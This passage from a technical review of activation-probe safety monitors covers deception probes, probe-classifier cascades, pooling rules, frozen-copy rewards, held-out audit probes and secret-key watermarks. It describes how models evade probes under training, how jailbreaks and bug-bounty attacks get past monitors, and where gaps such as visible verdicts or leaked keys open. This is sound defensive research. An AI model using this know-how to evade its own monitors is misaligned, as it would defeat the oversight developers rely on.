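The gains from targeted probes varied a lot. On a dataset where models contradict known facts under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than chance, while a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. On a game where the model is explicitly told to lie, the standard probe already scored 0.984, and the best targeted probe added 0.001.

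The 0.108 gain is an upper estimate, since Natarajan and colleagues chose each dataset's probe after seeing how all the probes did on that dataset. They acknowledge that the analysis is after the fact. Some of the gain must be luck. If 23 equally good probes had AUROCs that differed only by noise, with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best would beat the average by about 0.06. But they report that targeted probes often beat the standard one on synthetic data when the kind of deception is known in advance, which suggests that part of the gain is real.

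A developer monitoring a deployed model doesn't know which kind of deception to expect. The paper suggests that ensembles of specialized probes may work better than one universal detector, but their false positives accumulate when all of them run under the any-fires rule. The study covers 16 kinds of deception, and 16 probes with independent errors could each flag only about 0.06% of benign cases if the total is to stay at 1%. Probes with AUROCs around 0.8 catch very little at such a strict threshold. It is more practical to follow the paper's main advice and choose probes for the kinds of deception that matter most in a given deployment.

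Another response to the same problem is to train one probe on much more varied data. Natarajan and colleagues trained each probe on only about 200 facts. When they trained probes directly on examples from each test dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so a single layer did contain the information, and the probes trained on 200 facts had learned the wrong direction. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on 28 families of examples, and their probes kept improving up to the full 153,000 training examples. The modest gain from a universal probe is therefore probably due more to the small training sets than to a general limit of universal probes. However, the two studies used different models and tests, and nobody has yet directly compared a broad probe with a set of well-trained specialists.

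### Combining a probe with a text classifier

Monitors that work from different inputs have a better chance of making different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues combined their probe with a separate language model fine-tuned to classify the text of the exchange. The ensemble averages the two scores:

z = α·z_probe + (1 − α)·z_classifier

On the collected attacks, this combination did substantially better than either monitor alone. It also beat an ensemble of two text classifiers, although the second classifier takes far more compute to run than the probe. The probe's and the classifier's rankings of the attacks were less correlated than those of the two text classifiers, which fits the idea that the probe detects something the text classifiers miss. The researchers chose α on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights were nearly as good.

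In the production version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier. For that traffic, a weighted average of the two monitors' scores determines the decision, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. This system uses about an eighth as much compute as an earlier one that ran two text classifiers in sequence.

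A cascade like this saves money but depends heavily on its first stage. If the probe sends 95% of attacks to the second stage, which catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%, and no improvement to the text classifier can raise that above 95%. Averaging the two scores increases the dependence on the probe. If the alarm threshold is zero, a probe score of −3 and a classifier score of +2 average to −0.5, so the system raises no alarm even though the classifier alone would have. The any-fires rule avoids this weakness but would let through the false alarms of both.

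Anthropic then paid people to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one serious vulnerability, and no single method got detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is better evidence than a fixed collection of attacks, because the attackers could adjust to what they saw, but it doesn't establish that adding the probe made the system more robust. Attackers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on the earlier system, which used two text classifiers. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 on average, and would find one or none almost half the time.

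The number of attempts is also weak evidence about the most capable attackers. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Everyone in these tests used only prompts, so the results don't show how the ensemble would hold up against a model trained to evade both monitors.

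## Nonlinear probes and probes that read whole sequences

A developer can give a single probe a curved boundary instead of combining several linear probes. The developer also has to choose a pooling rule, which turns the scores of many tokens into one score for the whole text. The evidence so far suggests that the pooling rule matters more than a curved boundary for making a probe harder to evade.

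### What a curved boundary adds

Suppose one number in a model's activations records whether the model takes a statement to be true (+1) or false (−1), and another records whether it asserts the statement (+1) or denies it (−1). The model is lying when the two numbers differ.

| Belief, x₁ | Assertion, x₂ | Label | Score from a small MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | honest | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | honest | −1 |
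| +1 | −1 | lie | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | lie | +1 |

This is the exclusive-or pattern, and no linear probe can separate its honest cases from its lies. The midpoint of the two honest cases is (0, 0), and so is the midpoint of the two lies. By the averaging rule described earlier, a linear probe that separated them would have to score that point both above and below zero.

An MLP probe with one hidden layer has the score

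z(h) = v·ReLU(Wh + c) + b

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two hidden units are enough for the four points:

z = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − 1

This gives the scores in the last column of the table.

A nonlinear probe might not be necessary on a real model. If the model's later layers compute whether belief and assertion differ, and write the result to the residual stream along a separate direction, a linear probe can read it there. How much a curved boundary helps therefore has to be measured.

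### Polynomial probes

A polynomial probe adds products of activation values to the linear score. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, proposed truncated polynomial classifiers, which a developer can cut off at any degree n:

z_n(h) = w₀ + w·h + Σ_{k=2..n} Σ_{r=1..R} λ_{k,r} (u_{k,r}·h)^k

The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. Each later term projects the activation onto a learned direction u, raises the result to the power k and multiplies it by a learned coefficient λ. For the four points above, one squared term is enough, since (x₁ − x₂)² − 2 is +2 for the lies and −2 for the honest cases.

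The sum over R directions keeps the probe small. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a separate weight for every ordered pair would mean about 17 million weights, and one for every ordered triple about 69 billion. With R = 64, the value Oldfield and colleagues used, each degree takes about 262,000 weights.

Training starts with the linear probe and adds one degree of the polynomial at a time, freezing each degree before fitting the next. Stopping at any degree therefore gives a usable classifier, so the probe can stop early on easy prompts. It computes the linear score first, turns it into a probability of harm, and adds the next degree only if that probability lies between τ and 1 − τ. With τ at 0.1, the probe stops immediately on a prompt with a probability of 0.97 and continues on one with 0.6. On Gemma 3 27B, early stopping often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more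 parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

The gains in accuracy were small. The table gives F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, in percent) for detecting harmful prompts in the test set of WildGuardMix, a publicly available safety dataset.

| Model | Linear | MLP | Polynomial, degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
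| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

On Qwen3, the polynomial raised F1 from 95.77 to 97.62 on validation examples drawn from the same pool as the training data, but only from 85.53 to 85.57 on the test set. The extra flexibility mainly helped the probe fit the training distribution. More of the gain carried over to the test set on the other three models. On Llama, a probe with only pairwise products did slightly better than the full polynomial, with an F1 of 84.78.

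Oldfield and colleagues report larger gains over linear probes on particular categories of harmful prompt, of up to 10% in accuracy. They also value being able to see how much each pair of activation values adds to the score, but concede that the explanations involve too many pairs for people to read easily. They didn't test the probes against anyone trying to evade them.

### Whether a curved boundary is harder to evade

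There is little evidence that nonlinear probes are harder to evade than linear ones. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, training defeated both kinds of probe when they were frozen. Bailey and colleagues repeatedly retrained an MLP probe, but it still missed new attacks.

Nonlinearity doesn't seem to help with ordinary drift either. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compared frozen linear and MLP probes in nine cases where the underlying model changed. The false-positive rates of the linear and MLP probes drifted by similar amounts in all nine. Resetting the threshold brought both rates back to within a factor of two of the target.

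Curved boundaries could still have an advantage. An optimiser can follow the same direction from every starting point to cross a flat boundary, but not a curved one, so evading a curved boundary might take more steps. But gradients pass through an MLP as easily as through a linear probe, and nobody seems to have shown a large difference.

### From token scores to one score

Suppose a text has 100 tokens. One token somewhere in the middle scores +10, and the other 99 score −1. The table shows the final score under several pooling rules, where z_j is the score of token j and n is the number of tokens.

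| Pooling rule | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σ_j z_j | −0.89 |
| Maximum | max_j z_j | 10 |
| Sliding window of w = 10 tokens | max_t (1/w) Σ_{j=t−w+1..t} z_j | 0.1 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | max_j e_j, with e_j = α·z_j + (1 − α)·e_{j−1} | 4.5 |
| Attention | Σ_j a_j z_j, with a_j = exp(q·h_j) / Σ_i exp(q·h_i) | 5.6 |

With a threshold at zero, only the mean fails to flag the text. A text with no harmful token would have a mean of −1, so the one token raises the mean by only 0.11. The maximum keeps the token's full score. The sliding window reduces an isolated spike but preserves a run of high scores, so ten tokens in a row at +5 would give a score of 5.

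An attention probe learns a query vector q that sets each token's weight. The score of 5.6 assumes that q·h is 5 at the harmful token and 0 elsewhere, which gives that token 60% of the weight. Because the weights add up to 1, the token's share shrinks as the text grows. In a text of 900,000 tokens, it gets less than 0.02% of the weight and the final score is −0.998. The harmful token would need a q·h of about 13.7 to keep half the weight.

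Attention pooling needs little compute or memory while a model generates text. Kramár and colleagues show that the probe can store just a running average and a running total of the weights, updating both at each new token, instead of keeping the earlier activations.

The maximum has the opposite problem with long texts. Suppose a benign token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A text of n tokens causes a false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which is 0.1% for 100 tokens, 9.5% for 10,000 and more than 99.9% for 900,000. Keeping the false alarm rate at 1% for 900,000 tokens would require a chance per token of about 1 in 90 million. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the real rate would rise more slowly, but a threshold chosen on short texts can still be much too low for long ones.

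With a curved boundary, it also matters whether the developer averages before or after scoring. For a linear probe, the average of the token scores equals the score of the average activation. In the lying example, suppose half of the tokens are at (+1, −1) and half at (−1, +1). The MLP scores each token +1, so the mean score is +1. If the developer averages the activations first, they average to (0, 0), which the MLP scores −1, the same as an honest statement. Oldfield and colleagues averaged the activations first, which may be part of why their nonlinear probes gained so little.

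### The Gemini probes and long prompts

Kramár and colleagues ran into both problems when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, none of them long, and chose each threshold without using long prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts that were up to about a million tokens long and consisted mostly of ordinary code.

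Their nonlinear probes pass each token's activation through a small MLP before pooling. Most have ten heads, each with its own learned vectors, and add the heads' outputs together. The "MultiMax" design takes the maximum over tokens separately for each head:

z = Σ_k max_j (v_k·y_j)

where y_j is the MLP's output at token j and v_k is the scoring vector of head k. The design they selected for further tests computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and then takes the maximum over windows. In the example above, this would give the harmful token 94% of the weight in its window and a score of about 9.4, however long the text was.

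| Classifier | Pooling | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe | moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe | maximum, in use only | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | maximum | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
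| Selected probe | attention in windows, then maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | attention | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | none | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Probes that use a plain maximum do so badly on the weighted error because it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

The two linear rows are the best evidence for pooling. Kramár and colleagues trained both probes the same way and changed only the pooling rule afterwards, which cut the share of missed attacks from 99% to 2%. The attention probe has an MLP and a curved boundary, yet it missed 88%. Changing the pooling rule therefore nearly eliminated this failure, which a curved boundary reduced only a little, but pooling with a plain maximum raised far too many false alarms. The selected probe avoids most of them.

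The last attention probe shows that attention pooling can handle long prompts if it is trained on them. But million-token prompts produce so many activations that this training cost 22 times as much. The windowed design gets a similar result from short training data.

An automated search produced a similar result. Kramár and colleagues started with an attention probe and ran AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best of about 2,500 designs pooled with a maximum and a minimum over tokens. It missed 4.8% of the long attacks and flagged 1.7% of the long benign prompts. Its success on long prompts is less surprising because the search used some long prompts to score its designs. The differences in overall error between this probe and the windowed ones are not statistically significant.

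These results cover one model, one kind of misuse and probes at one middle layer that read only the prompt. The linear baseline was also weaker than it should have been. On a set of public classification tasks, the researchers' linear probe had a median AUROC of about 0.81, against about 0.95 for ordinary logistic regression, which they attribute to training settings tuned for larger probes. Better training would probably narrow the linear probe's gap with the larger probes on short prompts, but a linear probe that averages 900,000 tokens would probably still miss a request a few dozen tokens long.

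### Red teaming and the language-model classifier

The better pooling rule helped much less against attacks meant to get past a monitor. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write such attacks and used a judge model to confirm that the resulting answers were harmful. The selected probe missed 42% of these attacks, hardly better than the plain attention probe (43%) or the mean-pooled linear probe (48%). Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

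The attention probe with a plain maximum missed only 4%, but it flagged 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so its low miss rate reflects how often it fires more than how well it recognises attacks. On a collection of known jailbreaks, the selected probe and the attention probe each missed 2.4%, and the mean-pooled linear probe missed 70%.

The researchers then paired a probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe allows prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to Flash for a decision. This pairing had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. As with Anthropic's cascade,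 a harmful prompt that the probe allows never reaches the language model.

### Where the evidence sits in the text

Max pooling works well when a few tokens carry the evidence. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested detectors of made-up answers and found that max pooling beat mean pooling in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, with average gains of 1.5 to 2.1 AUROC points out of 100. This may be because a wrong name or date can occupy only a token or two.

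Taking the maximum works less well when the evidence is spread over the whole text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* looks for conversations where a bad answer could do serious harm, and identifying them often requires the full context. Attention, mean and softmax pooling (a mean that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens) did best, ahead of both the plain maximum and the sliding window. The maximum came close on only one dataset, a set of medical dialogues, where particular words may indicate high stakes.

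The pooling rule also has to suit how the developer fitted the probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token and used them to score every token. Taking the maximum of those scores was worse than using the last token's score alone in all six cases, by up to 0.10 AUROC. Kramár and colleagues also changed the pooling rule after training, but the change worked better for them, probably because they had trained their probes on all the tokens.

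Learned pooling needs enough suitable data. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, attention pooling roughly matched mean pooling on short answers once the researchers balanced the classes, but did substantially worse on longer ones. The probe has to learn both which tokens to attend to and how to score them, and it may not see enough harmful examples to learn both.

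### Pooling under reinforcement learning

Gupta and Jenner found in *RL-Obfuscation* that when models were trained with reinforcement learning to evade a fixed probe, mean- and median-pooled probes failed, while max-pooled and attention probes kept working. Whether the probe was linear or an MLP mattered less. This is the most direct evidence that pooling matters more than nonlinearity for resisting evasion.

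It comes from three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and from fairly short training. In the comparison across models, the researchers tightened the target only three times. The probes stayed fixed, and no gradients passed through them. Gupta and Jenner acknowledge that a failure to evade a probe may mean that the optimisation is difficult rather than that the probe is fundamentally robust. They suggest testing much larger models and training for far more steps next.

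The results for individual models are also less uniform than the summary suggests. Each of the three models was trained once against a max-pooled linear probe and once against an attention probe. In two of these six runs, the ratings of the model's answers for harmful usefulness fell nearly to the minimum, so those runs show little about obfuscation. In the other four, the models kept giving harmful answers and the probes still caught 94% to 98% of them at a 1% false positive rate. These results are encouraging, but four runs are a small sample.

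Attention pooling held up in this experiment but failed on Gemini's long prompts. These results are consistent because the training encouraged answers of about 200 tokens, which are too short for one token's share of the attention to shrink much. Relying on this result to protect a system with very long inputs would be a mistake.

### The cost of flexibility

A more flexible probe can behave in more ways where it has no training data. Take the earlier example with benign activations at 0 and harmful ones at +3 and −3, which no single linear probe can separate. The polynomial

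z(h) = h² − 2 − 0.05h⁴

scores the benign cases −2 and both harmful groups +2.95, so it fits the data perfectly. But at h = 5 it scores −8.25. Any activation beyond about 4.2 in either direction passes as benign, even though it lies further out than every harmful example. Nothing in the training data would reveal this.

Linear probes have untested regions too, because a linear probe's score doesn't change along any direction orthogonal to its weight vector w. But their mistakes are easier to predict, because the score always rises along w. An MLP or polynomial probe may have gaps that nobody would think to check, and an optimiser can reach one without being given its location.

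The Gemini results are consistent with this worry. Going from 10 to 20 heads in a MultiMax probe raised false alarms on long benign prompts from 8% to 82%, while both versions missed almost no long attacks. Because the probe takes a maximum over tokens, odd behavior on a single token can trigger a false alarm, and a million tokens of unfamiliar code offer many chances for that to happen. Results for these designs also varied a lot between random starting points, so some of the jump may be chance.

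Flexible probes trained on the same data can behave quite differently on new data, depending on their random starting point. Across 100 random starts, the best mean-pooled linear probe had a weighted test error only 0.3 percentage points below the median, while the gap for the attention probe was 2.0 points. Nonlinearity isn't the only cause, since the linear probe with a moving average varied even more.

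*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) takes the objection further and argues that nonlinear probes "cannot save us". It considers a model whose bad behaviour depends on a hidden trigger. If the trigger works like a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient method can tell from random ones, a probe can memorise its training examples but can't do better than guessing on new inputs. On this view, a more expressive probe would fit the training examples better but still fail to generalise.

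The theorem is a good reason not to expect guarantees, but weak evidence against nonlinear probes in practice. It also applies to linear probes, so it gives no reason to prefer them. The paper acknowledges that nonlinear probes may succeed where linear ones fail if the trigger is simpler than the one in the theorem. It isn't clear that ordinary training would ever produce a trigger that complex.

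The amount of training data seems a more practical guide. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions*, the mean-pooled probe did best on small training sets, and attention and softmax pooling needed more examples to overtake it. Oldfield and colleagues likewise expect their polynomials to need stronger regularisation, a penalty on complexity, when data is scarce. A developer with a few hundred labelled examples probably has too few for a flexible probe. In the example with harmful activations on both sides, two linear probes under the any-fires rule would work as well as the polynomial and would also flag everything further out.

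## Monitors kept out of the optimiser's reach

An optimiser can exploit a gap in a probe only if it can find that gap. A developer can therefore withhold the gradients or feedback that would lead an optimiser to the gaps, instead of closing them. The developer can run the probe on a frozen copy of the model while another copy trains, keep some probes out of training altogether, or choose the monitor with a secret key.

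### Running the probe on a frozen copy

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, models evaded frozen probes by shifting their activations. A developer can prevent this by saving a frozen copy of the model before training, giving it the text that the model in training writes, and running the probe on the copy's activations.

Suppose the model answers prompt x with text y, with probability π_θ(y | x), and the probe gives the reward r(h), where h is the activation it reads. The expected reward is

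J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · r(h(x, y))

and its gradient has two parts:

∇J = Σ_y r(h) · ∇π_θ(y | x) + Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · ∇r(h)

The first part changes which answers the model writes. The second changes an answer's score without changing its text, which is where obfuscation happens. If h comes from a frozen copy, it doesn't depend on θ, so the second part is zero. Reinforcement learning usually ignores the second part even without a frozen copy, but each update still changes the model's activations, so the score of a given answer can drift as a side effect. A frozen copy also prevents this drift, so two models that write the same answers with the same frequency get the same reward, whatever their activations look like.

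A frozen copy with a probe on top is in effect a text classifier, so training can still teach the model to write text that the probe misjudges. Cundy and Gleave's probe also didn't use activations from the model being trained, but when the probe was weak, their GRPO models learned to tell lies that it missed.

Training against probes has a precedent. A commenter on Nanda's post points out that a reward model with a linear output is basically a probe on the last layer of a language model, and developers have trained against such models before without obvious harm to interpretability.

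### Rewarding corrections of made-up claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) tested a frozen copy on hallucinations, the false claims that models make up. They trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers.

One probe marks the factual claims in each answer, and another estimates whether each claim is made up. When the second probe fires, the model receives the claim again in a separate context and generates a decision to maintain, retract or correct it, then a short passage that carries out the decision. Two more probes score these passages, one for retractions and one for corrections. Gemini 2.5 Pro provided the labels for all four probes, using web search to check the claims.

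The reward is a product:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma scores legibility and relevance from the text. The reward multiplies these scores by the probe's score, so gibberish that fools the probe gets little reward. For example, a passage that scores 0.95 on the probe but only 0.1 for legibility gets at most 0.095. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers also adjusted the reward to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at about 60 to 40.

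During training, the reward probes read the original model's activations. At evaluation they read the trained model's activations, so only one model has to be kept in memory.

After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from passages that resolved a false claim, and 35 came from inserting the passages while the model was still writing its answer, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. For each passage, the system also generated 32 candidates and used the reward probes to help choose one.

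Without the insertions, the reduction was 31%. The untrained model achieved about the same reduction with the same monitoring and with insertions. Much of the 58% therefore comes from running the probes at deployment rather than from the reward.

There is little sign that the model learned to evade the probes. It made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it didn't improve by saying less. Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons, which suggests that their general quality hadn't changed. The reward probes also chose equally good passages whether they read the original model or the trained one. That last test used a single training run, and because it depends only on how the probes rank the passages, it would not reveal a shift that moved all the scores together.

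The monitoring probes were not part of the reward. The probe that detects false claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out examples from the original model. On the trained model's answers without insertions, 88% of its alarms were correct and it caught 61% of the false claims. With insertions, the figures were 85% and 56%. These numbers don't isolate the effect of training, because in this test the probe also relied on another probe to find the claims.

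A bigger worry is that Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and measured the final hallucination rate, using much the same prompts and tools. If the model had learned to write false claims that Gemini accepts, both its reward and its measured hallucination rate would have improved. Prasad and colleagues checked many labels by hand, and web search should make Gemini harder to fool than a probe, so this probably doesn't explain the whole result.

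### Why the model improved instead of evading

Prasad and colleagues conclude that correcting mistakes was easier for the model to learn than fooling the probe, though they accept that more optimisation could change this. The comparison with Cundy and Gleave supports their explanation. In that experiment, an undetected lie earned twice as much reward as the truth, so the model had an incentive to find lies that the probe missed. In the Goodfire experiment, a false correction that the probe accepts earns no more reward than an accepted true one. The model also has an easy honest option, because it can retract a claim without knowing the right answer.

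The model might still shift towards false corrections if the probe scores them higher than true ones, for instance because they sound more specific, but the pressure to do so would be weaker than in Cundy and Gleave's experiment.

Another drawback of a frozen copy is that it processes only the text, so it has no access to what the trained model has learned since the copy was made. Better training can't fix this. The limitation matters little for hallucinations if the copy encodes roughly the same facts as the trained model. But if the trained model learns something new and then lies about it, the copy may be unable to detect the lie.

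The copy also costs more than an ordinary probe, because a second model has to process every answer the developer scores. But Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards over the first 300 steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

### Probes held back for an audit

A developer can fit several probes before training, use some in the reward or the loss, and save the rest to check the finished model. If the training probes' scores improve but the held-out probes still detect the old behaviour, the model has probably learned to evade the training probes. If the results from both groups match tests of the model's behaviour, the improvement is more likely to be real.

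Wehner and Fritz used held-out probes for this purpose in their toxicity experiments. Compared with the run without a penalty, the run with a single-probe penalty reduced that probe's AUROC about three times as much as that of the held-out probes. One would expect this if the model partly evades the training probe, but both losses were tiny and came from one seed.

An audit also needs a suitable threshold. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies reinforcement learning that can teach a model to bluff on problems whose answers can't be derived. A probe fitted before this training gives positive scores to problems it classes as solvable. In ten runs where the model's behaviour collapsed, average scores ended up between +2 and +13 for unsolvable problems and between +22 and +27 for solvable ones. With its original threshold of zero, the probe would class a typical unsolvable problem as solvable. Its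 AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, so it would have worked well with a new threshold. An auditor who reused the old one would have concluded that the probe was broken or, worse, that the model no longer faced any unsolvable problems.

It isn't clear how much keeping a probe out of the gradient protects it. Nanda is less worried about training that doesn't pass gradients through a probe, but says he doesn't know how much harder this makes the probe to break. A commenter on his post, by contrast, expects gradients through a probe to mostly break that one probe, and reinforcement learning to teach the model a more general way to avoid detection that would also defeat held-out probes.

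The evidence is not conclusive, but it favours not passing gradients through probes, at least over short runs. In the Mistral experiments described earlier, gradients through one probe damaged others too, while a reward from a frozen copy left the original probe working.

The main limit of a held-out probe is that evasion can generalise. *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) found that models fine-tuned to evade some probes also evaded probes not used in the fine-tuning, including ones fitted afterwards. The researchers deliberately trained for evasion as a stress test, so the result shows that such generalisation is possible, not that ordinary training is likely to produce it. Ensembles across layers and nonlinear probes lost less recall than a single linear probe, but the loss was still substantial.

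A held-out probe is therefore better evidence when it differs from the training probes in more than its data. Two linear probes for the same property at the same layer may well miss the same cases. A developer could hold back a probe for a related property, a probe of another type, or a method that doesn't use activations at all. A pass would still be weaker evidence than a failure, because several different monitors can miss the same thing.

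Developers can also make an audit less informative by acting on its results. Suppose a training recipe produces an honest model 10% of the time, an evasive model that fails the audit 85% of the time, and an evasive model that passes 5% of the time. A model that passes has a one in three chance of being evasive (5% out of 15%), and a developer who keeps retraining until a model passes will always end up with one that passes. The developer never trained against the held-out probe, but has still searched for models that pass it. The same happens on a smaller scale when a developer uses held-out probes to pick a checkpoint or tune the KL penalty. To keep the audit informative, the developer should run it rarely, and respond to a failure by finding its cause instead of just retraining.

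### Drawing the monitor at random

Keeping a monitor secret can also help against outsiders. The simplest way is to train a pool of probes and draw one at random, which is a mixed strategy in game theory. Suppose an attack evades eight of ten probes. If the developer draws one probe and keeps it, the attack has an 80% chance of working every time. If the developer draws a new probe for each request, the attack has only an 11% chance of passing ten requests in a row (0.8¹⁰).

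This does not stop an attack that evades all ten probes. Probes for the same property also tend to be similar, so an outsider can fit a similar probe and practise evading it. Wehner and Fritz's ten probes have an average cosine similarity of 0.25, far above the typical magnitude of about 0.016 (1/√4096) for two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space.

Random directions are much harder to guess, but in an ordinary model they carry hardly any information about harm. In *Robust Safety Monitoring of Language Models via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) address this by fine-tuning the model so that its activations align with a random direction w when it writes something harmful. A secret key k is the seed used to generate w at a chosen layer, so each key gives a different monitor.

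For each token t, let c_t be the cosine similarity between the activation and w. The training loss is

harmful answer: Σ_t [KL_t − λ · a_t · c_t]

benign answer: Σ_t [KL_t + λ · a_t · c_t]

KL_t is the KL penalty at token t, and λ sets the strength of the signal. The weight a_t rises from 0 where the harmful content begins to 1 at the end of the answer, so the signal is strongest where the harm is clearest. Lowering this loss raises the cosine similarity on harmful answers and reduces it on benign ones. In use, the monitor averages the similarity over the answer and flags the answer if the average exceeds a threshold set on benign examples.

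### What the key buys

The threat model assumes that the opponent knows the algorithm and can send the model unlimited prompts, but doesn't have the key and can't see the model's activations or the monitor's verdicts. The opponent can still build their own version of the monitor with a different key, find attacks that evade it, and try those attacks on the real system.

Aremu and colleagues watermarked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and compared the watermark with two text classifiers and an ordinary activation probe. The table shows the share of harmful answers each monitor missed on four collections of jailbreaks, at a 1% false-positive rate.

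| Jailbreak collection | LlamaGuard | QwenGuard | Activation probe | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 64% | 61% | 33% | 46% |
| DeepInception | 85% | 77% | 86% | 67% |
| Multilingual | 66% | 39% | 62% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 90% | 88% | 75% | 68% |

The watermark did best on three of the four, but it still missed more than half of the harmful answers on average. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 52% over the text classifiers, which seems to be the AUROC gap with LlamaGuard on the multilingual attacks, where LlamaGuard did worse than chance. The watermark's average AUROC was only slightly higher than the activation probe's (0.93 against 0.91). On BeaverTails, a set of ordinary harmful requests, the watermark missed more than any of the other three.

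These results are also weaker evidence about adaptive attacks than they seem. Aremu and colleagues present the attacks as adaptive, but an appendix lists the same AUROCs for the watermark under the label "non-adaptive". In a more relevant experiment, they collected prompts that evaded the monitor for one key and tried them against monitors with other keys. Fewer of the prompts worked, so the key provides some protection. The researchers attribute the remaining successes to harmful answers that produce a weak signal under any key. Changing the key can't fix those, because the model hasn't learned to mark them.

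The method worked better for narrow targets. In another test, the researchers taught a model personal details about 20 fictional people and gave each person a separate secret direction. The monitors caught about 80% of attempts to extract the details, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The method may have worked better here because "reveals this person's password" is a much clearer category than "harmful".

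Watermarking also lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 84% to 77%, though most other benchmarks changed by less than two points. A developer would have to weigh that loss against a fairly small gain over an ordinary probe, which doesn't change the model.

### If the key leaks or the verdicts are visible

If an opponent learns the key, the monitor becomes a fixed linear detector with a known direction, and the randomness no longer protects it. To change the key, the provider has to fine-tune the model again, because the model has learned to signal along the old direction. Fine-tuning took about four GPU hours for the 7-billion-parameter model, but a large commercial model would also need new safety and quality tests.

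The watermarked weights have to stay secret too, since anyone who has them can probably work out the direction. Aremu and colleagues suggest that their method is especially relevant to open-weight models, but this makes sense only if the provider starts from a public model and keeps the watermarked version private.

A more ordinary risk is that opponents can see the verdicts. A service that blocks flagged answers reveals a verdict with every request. At the miss rates in the table, an opponent who could keep trying would need an average of one and a half to three harmful answers to get one past the monitor, without learning anything about the key.

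The monitor is more useful if it stays silent and a single alarm leads to an investigation. If misses were independent, an opponent who wanted five harmful answers would avoid every alarm 14% of the time with the AutoDAN attacks and 0.5% of the time with the multilingual ones. The true chances are higher because a prompt that works once will often work again. Still, a secret monitor seems better suited to catching persistent misuse afterwards than to blocking it as it happens. A provider that needs to block harmful answers immediately could use a different monitor for that and keep the secret one for review.

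## Latent and obfuscated adversarial training of the model

Like the watermark, latent adversarial training (LAT) and obfuscated adversarial training (OAT) change the model and leave the detector alone, but they don't rely on a secret key. LAT trains a model to behave well under the worst activation perturbations a search can find. OAT trains a model so that a frozen probe can still detect harmful behaviour under attack. Researchers have tested LAT far more, but only OAT is meant to help a monitor.

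### The LAT objective

A developer who wants a model to resist attacks can search for inputs that make it misbehave and train it to behave well on them. This is slow with text, because an optimiser can't adjust a word by a small amount, and the model may still fail on inputs that nobody thought to look for. LAT moves the search inside the model. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into f, the layers up to a chosen point, and g, the layers after it. Their objective is

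min_θ Σ_i max_{‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε} L(g(f(x_i) + δ_i), y_i)

Here x_i is an input, y_i is the output the developer wants, θ stands for the model's weights, and L is the loss. The search looks for the change δ_i that raises the loss most when added to the activations. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss despite that change.

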